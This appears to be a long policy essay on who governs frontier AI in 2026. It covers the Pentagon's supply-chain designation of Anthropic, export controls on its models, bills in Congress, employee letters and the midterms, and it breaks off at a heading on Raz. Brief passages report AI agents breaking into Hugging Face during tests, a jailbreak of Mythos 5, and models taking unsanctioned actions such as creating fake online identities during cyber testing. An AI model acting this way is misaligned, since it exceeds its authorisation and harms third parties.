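The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Amodei refused two days later, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

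Hegseth then wrote on social media that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label for products that somebody might sabotage or manipulate. The legal restrictions were narrower than those in his post. According to MeriTalk, by April, after the first court rulings, contractors couldn't use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for other customers, and Anthropic could still work with other agencies.

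Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating its military policy. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes. Its objection was therefore mainly to a supplier having a say. That objection is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. An army that relies on a company's software also needs to know that the software will work in a crisis.

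Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. In his public refusal, he argued that today's models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from scattered data that the government may legally buy. In his view, "any lawful use" would have allowed things that Congress had never considered.

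Companies and governments can usually refuse a contract if they dislike its terms, including what the product may be used for. If the Pentagon had only ended its contract, Anthropic would have had little to sue over. But the Pentagon also labelled the company a security risk, which stopped other firms from using Claude in their defence work.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The Pentagon relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, according to the company's court brief (Anthropic, 2026). A judge in California provisionally blocked one designation in March, and in August she ruled that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026).

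The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. On 25 September the judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Every frontier company trains its models to refuse some requests, so a broad reading of that argument could apply to any of them.

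On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that a contractor is hostile, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, even though another court has found its parallel designation illegal.

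### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted wording that allowed "all lawful purposes", and Altman said the Pentagon shared OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and to autonomous weapons without human responsibility. But in the contract language OpenAI published, the limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract locked in those standards as they stood at the time, although critics doubted that the published wording did so.

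Altman soon admitted that the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon then added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters and ran its models only in the cloud, which made it harder to install them in a weapon.

The Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look similar to the ones it had refused from Anthropic. The main difference was that OpenAI defined most of its limits by citing existing law, which left the government more room to interpret them. Congress could settle the dispute over who decides. If it banned fully autonomous weapons, a contract for "any lawful use" would no longer permit them, whichever company had signed it. In June, Amodei proposed a narrower ban on using such weapons inside the United States.

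### The voluntary review of new models

Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May. Technology leaders had already gathered at the White House when he cancelled the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites his concern that the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns as well, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

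The version that Trump signed privately on 2 June cut the government's review of a new model from 90 days to 30 (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The order invites developers to show their most capable models to federal agencies before release and imposes no new mandatory rules. The National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks for the review, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). OpenAI published a similar plan the same day for a government tester without a veto, but it wanted testing to become compulsory.

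CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to release it. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. This gives incumbents an advantage whatever the rules require, because a start-up can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen.

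The review also became less voluntary than it looked. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as de facto licensing and pointed out that the public didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. The government had already shown in June what could happen when a company refused a request.

### How the government stopped Fable 5

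Officials told Anthropic that the release of Claude Fable 5 would be the order's first test, according to sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Government agencies had tested the model and approved it days before launch, people close to the matter said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

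Another company then claimed to have jailbroken Mythos 5, the closely related model, by getting around its safeguards. The Irish Times reported that Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, had shared findings with the company, and that its chief executive discussed the issue with US officials on 12 June. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that same day, 12 June, and gave it 90 minutes.

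The order required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic disabled both models. By 30 June the Commerce Department had authorised their release to certain trusted partners.

Earlier in June, before Fable 5 came out, Amodei had called for a government power to block releases, with independent tests, fixed criteria and limits on the agency. Commerce instead used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and didn't publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. Nationality is also a poor guide to who might misuse a model for hacking.

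It isn't clear that export law covers this order. A Harvard Law Review essay explains that the rules apply when somebody releases controlled technology to a foreign person, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access doesn't count as a release. The order restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled output. A court might eventually reject this use of the law, but Anthropic had to respond within 90 minutes.

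Officials blamed Anthropic for not taking their requests seriously enough. In their account, the company could have avoided the order by cooperating more. If so, the administration expected companies to follow requests that were not legally binding. The think tank Third Way calls the result "ad hoc governance" because the White House can decide whether a model is released without first announcing a standard it must meet.

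### Slowing down and working with China

Trump's response to calls for a slowdown is clearest in the documents he signed. He shortened the review in the June order, and the September accord sets no limit on the speed of AI progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The White House later gave the companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

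He has been more willing to talk to China about accidents than to agree with it on limits. The September hotline for AI incidents doesn't restrict what either country may build, and Amodei wanted coordination to go further. Because the administration is concerned about competitiveness, it is unlikely to agree to limit how fast AI is developed unless China accepts the same limit.

### Four bills in Congress

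Members of Congress have proposed stronger controls than the White House has. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, which would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason magazine reported in November. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

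| Bill | Who would test | Who could block a model | Company proposals visible in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The government | Independent evaluators, as in Anthropic's framework; no sign of OpenAI's preemption |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release | Licensing, which Altman proposed in 2023 and opposed in 2025 |
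| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Embedded evaluators and pacing, as in Amodei's September essay |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not reported | The law itself would forbid superintelligence | None of the main company plans goes this far |

The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to private bodies. Under the July version, an official in the Commerce Department would license and supervise the verifiers, much as the commission would in Ball's plan. Developers would have to report on new models and serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

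Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, had openly welcomed the companies' calls for regulation. On 13 September, within days of Amodei's essay, he praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law requiring them everywhere, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The timing and subject both suggest company influence. But Hashim and colleagues mention evaluators inside companies only in connection with the SAFE AI Act, so Schiff's own bill may not include the idea he praised.

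The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposals. It would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally and before release, and it would require models to meet government standards. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

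The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, don't present it as the companies' plan. Sara Jacobs said "No industry gets to police itself" and complained that the companies write their own rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She also called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Amodei's June essay uses a similar phrase, but the expression is common in American debates about federal law.

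Campaigners had asked for several of the same things. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They also wanted mandatory independent evaluation and room for stricter state laws. Much of the SAFE AI Act's content therefore has at least two possible sources. The power to limit the growth of capabilities is more distinctive, but employees of the frontier companies had also called for tools to control its pace.

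Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, has a clearer origin. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says it "responds directly" to the employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". But the bill would only have CAISI track how well AI systems improve their successors. That might help with a slowdown, but it wouldn't build the international tools the employees wanted. So Congress can take up the concern in a public statement without granting most of the request.

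The SAFE AI Act's greatest weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, yet Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of agents could be 6 to 12 months away. The bill also has only one Republican sponsor, and despite the Democrats' success in the midterms, it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

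### Europe's two answers to company pressure

European governments have more experience refusing American AI companies. On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the digital market, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

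The threat did little for OpenAI in public, but quieter pressure from European companies came closer to changing the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, its leading AI developer, and Germany also had a model developer. The final Act still placed binding duties on these developers, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies also borrow from governments, as Anthropic did when it used the same threshold in its June framework.

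In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the EU's AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August as planned. But in November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay.

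The letter may have helped cause the delay, but so may American pressure and the late arrival of the technical standards that companies needed to comply. The delay mattered most to businesses that sell or use AI for particular purposes. Frontier developers still had to follow the rules for their models, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine them for breaches.

The AI Act wouldn't have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European defence ministry wanted "any lawful use" of a model, other laws and its contract with the supplier would set the limits.

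### China's proposals and its companies

In China the state makes the main proposals for governing AI, and companies rarely challenge them in public. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with an action plan that emphasised safety, shared development and help for poorer countries. No Chinese chief executive has published a rival plan for legislation and criticised the government when it chose another, as Amodei has.

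Within China, the government acts before a product reaches the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, but they did so through an industry alliance with close links to the state. Their promises resemble those that American companies made to the White House, but are even weaker evidence of what the companies would have written on their own.

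Chinese developers sometimes warn about AI. At a state-backed internet conference in November 2025, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli said AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and technology companies should help protect society, but he didn't ask for a new law. Companies can influence policy in other ways. China's government softened its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, after comments from industry and academics, and exempted research that companies hadn't offered to the public.

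In China, the state clearly has the last word, so when a company praises the state's plan, outsiders can't tell whether it agrees. In the United States, Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, win in one court and keep publishing proposals that the president disliked.

### What would make the shift last

American officials have relied mainly on powers that Congress created for other purposes. Export controls and purchasing rules let them act within hours, without a vote, but companies can't know what will prompt officials to use these powers. A later president could stop using them just as quickly. Companies still decide how fast to train their models and how to use them internally, except where California or another state holds companies to their own frameworks. Under the accord, companies also choose their own auditors.

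A law that gave an agency published criteria and a right to block models would be better evidence of a lasting change than another emergency order. The agency would also need money. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, according to Third Way. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in outside evaluation over five years, which averages $200 million a year, about thirteen times CAISI's budget.

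The agency's first difficult decision would test whether the government has the last word. If the agency blocked a model from a company on good terms with the White House, explained why, and won when the company appealed, that would be better evidence than stopping a model from a company the president dislikes. The government has already done the latter to Anthropic without a new law. The Pentagon case could shift power toward companies. If the full appeals court sides with Anthropic, they will have firmer grounds for putting limits in their government contracts, at least until Congress decides which uses are lawful.

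## Can employees, campaigners and voters contest the companies' account?

Governments can block a model or cancel a contract. Employees, campaigners and voters usually have to pressure a company less directly, by quitting, damaging its reputation or electing politicians who will regulate it. They have more trouble disputing what a company says about its own models, because the company holds most of the evidence.

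### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that once AI automates AI research, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day.

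The letter asked nothing of the companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' article on the executives' manifestos attributed that help to OpenAI researchers. The difference matters because researchers may draft a letter as private citizens, but neither article explains what they changed or whether managers asked them to.

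The companies had also made similar requests first. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and OpenAI soon joined it in calling for an international watchdog, as Gizmodo reported.

Some signatories also show signs of independence from their employers. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may just value their privacy, but people who are only repeating their employer's position have little reason to stay anonymous. A few signatories also went well beyond the letter, including Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that the world might soon urgently want "an indefinite ban on AI development".

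By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. The letter is therefore good evidence that many of the people closest to the technology are worried, but it resembles a joint statement by senior staff and their employers more than a challenge from rank-and-file employees.

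Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for years, thought the letter played down the danger. The letter opens by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft, but thought fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

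### Staff who challenged their employers

In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and asked the companies for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. California's SB 53 has since provided some protection. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers, and the company may not punish them for it. The law doesn't give the same protection to someone who tells a journalist.

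In early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. It soon tightened the terms, but critics outside the company had also demanded this, so the employees' influence is hard to judge.

Resignations draw more attention. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, left Anthropic on 7 September and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, "is acting responsibly". Two colleagues still at Anthropic supported parts of his account, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and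 said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees are more worried.

Amodei warns of catastrophe in his essays, so Hubinger's estimate doesn't contradict the company. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more awkward for Anthropic, which justifies building frontier models partly by saying that it will be more careful than its rivals.

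By November the doubts extended to particular models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and others feared that executives would put profits first. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many employees agree with them. An Anthropic spokesperson didn't dispute the difficulty and said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

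Anthropic announced a pause in general releases six days later. The story may have added to the pressure, but the company had already delayed pretraining of its next model.

### What researchers could demand

Losing its researchers is the one thing a company can't easily ignore. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argued in early 2025 that researchers have more power than their chief executives' fame suggests. An AI technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The investor suggested that staff organise to elect a representative to the company's board, or form works councils, elected bodies that management has to consult.

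Works councils are common in Germany. Employees of German companies with more than 2,000 domestic workers also elect half of the supervisory board, but shareholders normally choose the chair, who can break a tie. An employee representative on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic could see internal evidence before the public did and make executives answer questions about it. That would give staff more than an open letter can, though secrecy rules might stop the representative from telling anyone else.

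The Brookings essay admits that executives control the enormous training budgets and that companies can replace people who resign. Employees also may not use their power to make AI safer. In the most effective staff revolt at an AI company, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in November 2023 to leave unless the board brought back Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. They succeeded within days, overriding the board that supervised him. Many employees also owned equity that would lose value if the company collapsed, and the same incentive could discourage them from demanding a slowdown.

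Automation may also weaken employees' position. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. If models take over more of the research, losing a researcher will harm a company less.

### Campaigners and the Pope

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a "Statement on Superintelligence". It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but not the heads of the leading AI companies.

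The statement differs from the employees' letter mainly in its condition about public support. Its signatories wanted development of superintelligence to stop by default until the public agreed to it, even if the companies solved the technical problems, while the employees wanted governments to have tools for slowing AI. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in 2026 would make a similar ban law.

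Executives' warnings can also help people who want much stricter rules. Amodei's September essay prompted lawmakers to call for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries the same week to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place. Criticism from campaigners also led Anthropic to promise to revise its leaked draft bill.

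Pope Leo XIV has questioned the companies' account on different grounds. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour", and compared it to the industrial revolution that Leo XIII had addressed in 1891. In a January 2026 message, he worried that a handful of companies controlled AI. In May 2026 he devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its presentation.

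The Pope depends less on the companies' disclosures than a safety campaigner does, because he can argue about dignity or work without access to an unreleased model. But he can't use those arguments to show that a particular model is dangerous. No company has to obey him, though Olah's presence suggests that at least one wanted to take part in the discussion.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

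Campaigners can face legal demands from the companies they criticise. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home in August, and that it demanded his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was then campaigning for.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop its restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. Kwon said the brief raised questions about who was funding the group, and that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit.

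His explanation is reasonable for questions about Encode's links to Musk. It is less convincing for the request about SB 53, which had little to do with the lawsuit, or for the subpoena to The Midas Project, which said that Musk had never funded it. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said that insurers later refused to cover it because of the dispute. A small non-profit might therefore hesitate to criticise OpenAI, even if OpenAI only wanted evidence for its case.

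The subpoenas also drew a rare public objection from a senior employee. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He still worked at OpenAI when he signed the July 2026 letter.

### What the public told pollsters

Most Americans have little confidence in either AI companies or the government's ability to regulate AI. In a Pew survey of 5,410 US adults, taken in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively.

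Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Of those surveyed, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. When asked who should test AI for safety, 72% favoured independent experts. That is closer to the schemes for licensed outside evaluators than to a system in which either a company or a federal agency does all the testing.

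In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned just before it published its statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. The figure combines these two positions, and the institute had an obvious interest in the result. Most respondents had probably thought little about superintelligence before the survey.

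A company can ignore a poll more easily than an election. Politicians have to decide what counts as "strong public buy-in" before they can vote on it, and these surveys don't settle that.

### Company money on both sides of the midterms

Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections. Groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that favoured lighter regulation spent $27.9 million.

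| Network | Main backers | What it wanted | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | One federal law in place of state laws, and lighter rules | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
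| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI-industry money harmful to candidates | All the candidates they opposed lost |

Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First. Gage describes the whole network as Anthropic-funded, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that the company barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections. Amodei's personal donation had no such restriction. Elections were therefore an odd way to contest the companies' account, since voters could choose between candidates backed by an OpenAI executive and candidates backed by Anthropic's chief executive.

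The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. The first two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, out of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. He lost in June. He said afterwards that the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

The networks were more cautious after that. By late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. If so, voters influenced the industry's behaviour before they cast a ballot. But such groups also spend on safe seats to earn the gratitude of politicians who will win anyway, a strategy that *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes in the cryptocurrency industry.

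Voters couldn't always see where the money went. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Whether AI decided the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). How the candidates fared doesn't show that so clearly. If voters had mainly rewarded support for AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done well too, but party seems to have mattered more. Gage also warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from the Democratic wave. Jon Husted, the Ohio senator whom both Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed, lost even though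 the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to help him.

Analysts disagreed about how much AI affected votes. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that it hadn't decided most votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) disagreed, because most voters had told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thought anger about data centres had helped Democrats. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a lifelong Democrat could have given that answer and voted as usual, and the question didn't separate AI from data centres.

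The local measures had much clearer results, with voters going against data centres in 40 of 41 of them across ten states. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed building one in their own community. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also included opposition to data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

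Frontier companies can't ignore a ban on data centre construction, because they need the computing power. But a vote against a data centre doesn't show whether voters want Amodei's blocking power, OpenAI's tests without a veto or a ban on superintelligence. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027.

### Evidence that comes from the companies

People can judge a data centre by their electricity bills, the noise and the view from the road, but they have no such direct evidence about an unreleased model. Much of what critics said about dangerous models in 2026 began with a company's announcement, including what they said about Mythos and the Hugging Face attack. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot". The lawmakers had good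 reason to say so, but the AI companies had supplied many of those reports and decided what to include.

That evidence can still hurt the company that releases it, and outsiders sometimes find their own. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, but Hugging Face needed OpenAI's internal records to fully understand what had happened. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber testing, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). This is among the best independent evidence available, although the institute relies on companies for early access to models.

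Public scorecards have a similar weakness. A low grade gives a company a reason to disclose more, but it doesn't show voters what the company does in private. In one scorecard that Axios described, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba failed the safety framework category because they hadn't published any frameworks. When Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed the July letter, he called for more openness about training and internal use, arguing that the public can't make democratic decisions without that information.

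News coverage can make the problem worse. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of Oxford University studied 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the articles' sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government.

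The study is old, and newspapers now report far more on AI's dangers. Mills's story shows that journalists can also bypass a company's press office by talking to its staff. Counting the sources in the 2026 coverage would show whether this is common, especially if the count separated official spokespeople from employees who speak without permission.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the critical safety incidents that companies and the public report to it. Voters may therefore learn how many incidents there were, but not which company was responsible.

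## Does knowing more give a right to decide?

Even with complete incident reports, voters would know less about AI than the people who build it. Few people argue openly that knowing more gives companies a right to rule, and both Amodei and OpenAI say that elected governments should have the final say. But as Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a few private firms already largely decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, although states keep strong powers over the firms. Political philosophers have long debated whether superior knowledge could justify that kind of power.

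### Estlund on experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this entitles those people to give orders. He calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy, and asks the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Like many philosophers, he uses "authority" to mean only rightful authority, the power to make it somebody's duty to obey.

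His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some people really do know better than others what a government should do.
2. Anyone who gives binding orders needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept.
3. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, even when the experts are genuine.
4. So "I know best" doesn't justify giving orders, even when it is true.

Estlund doesn't count every point of view as reasonable. People who think their race should rule others, for example, get no veto. But he thinks that even if the pope knew God's will, nobody could justly force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine. The third step fits AI well because the experts disagree, and someone can trust Huang's judgement over Amodei's without being crazy or vicious.

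People often defer to doctors, but a doctor may operate mainly because the patient has agreed. Most citizens have never agreed to be governed, even by a democracy, so Estlund looks for another basis for democratic authority and uses the jury as a model. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. A coin toss would treat both sides equally, but nobody would have much reason to respect the result. Estlund thinks democracy does better than chance and is the most reliable method that reasonable people could all accept. Experts can still help by informing voters and legislators.

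The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Caplan has a point about the second step, because a believer in expert rule has no reason to accept it. But someone would still have to choose the experts, and rival AI executives would probably not choose each other.

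### Raz's service conception

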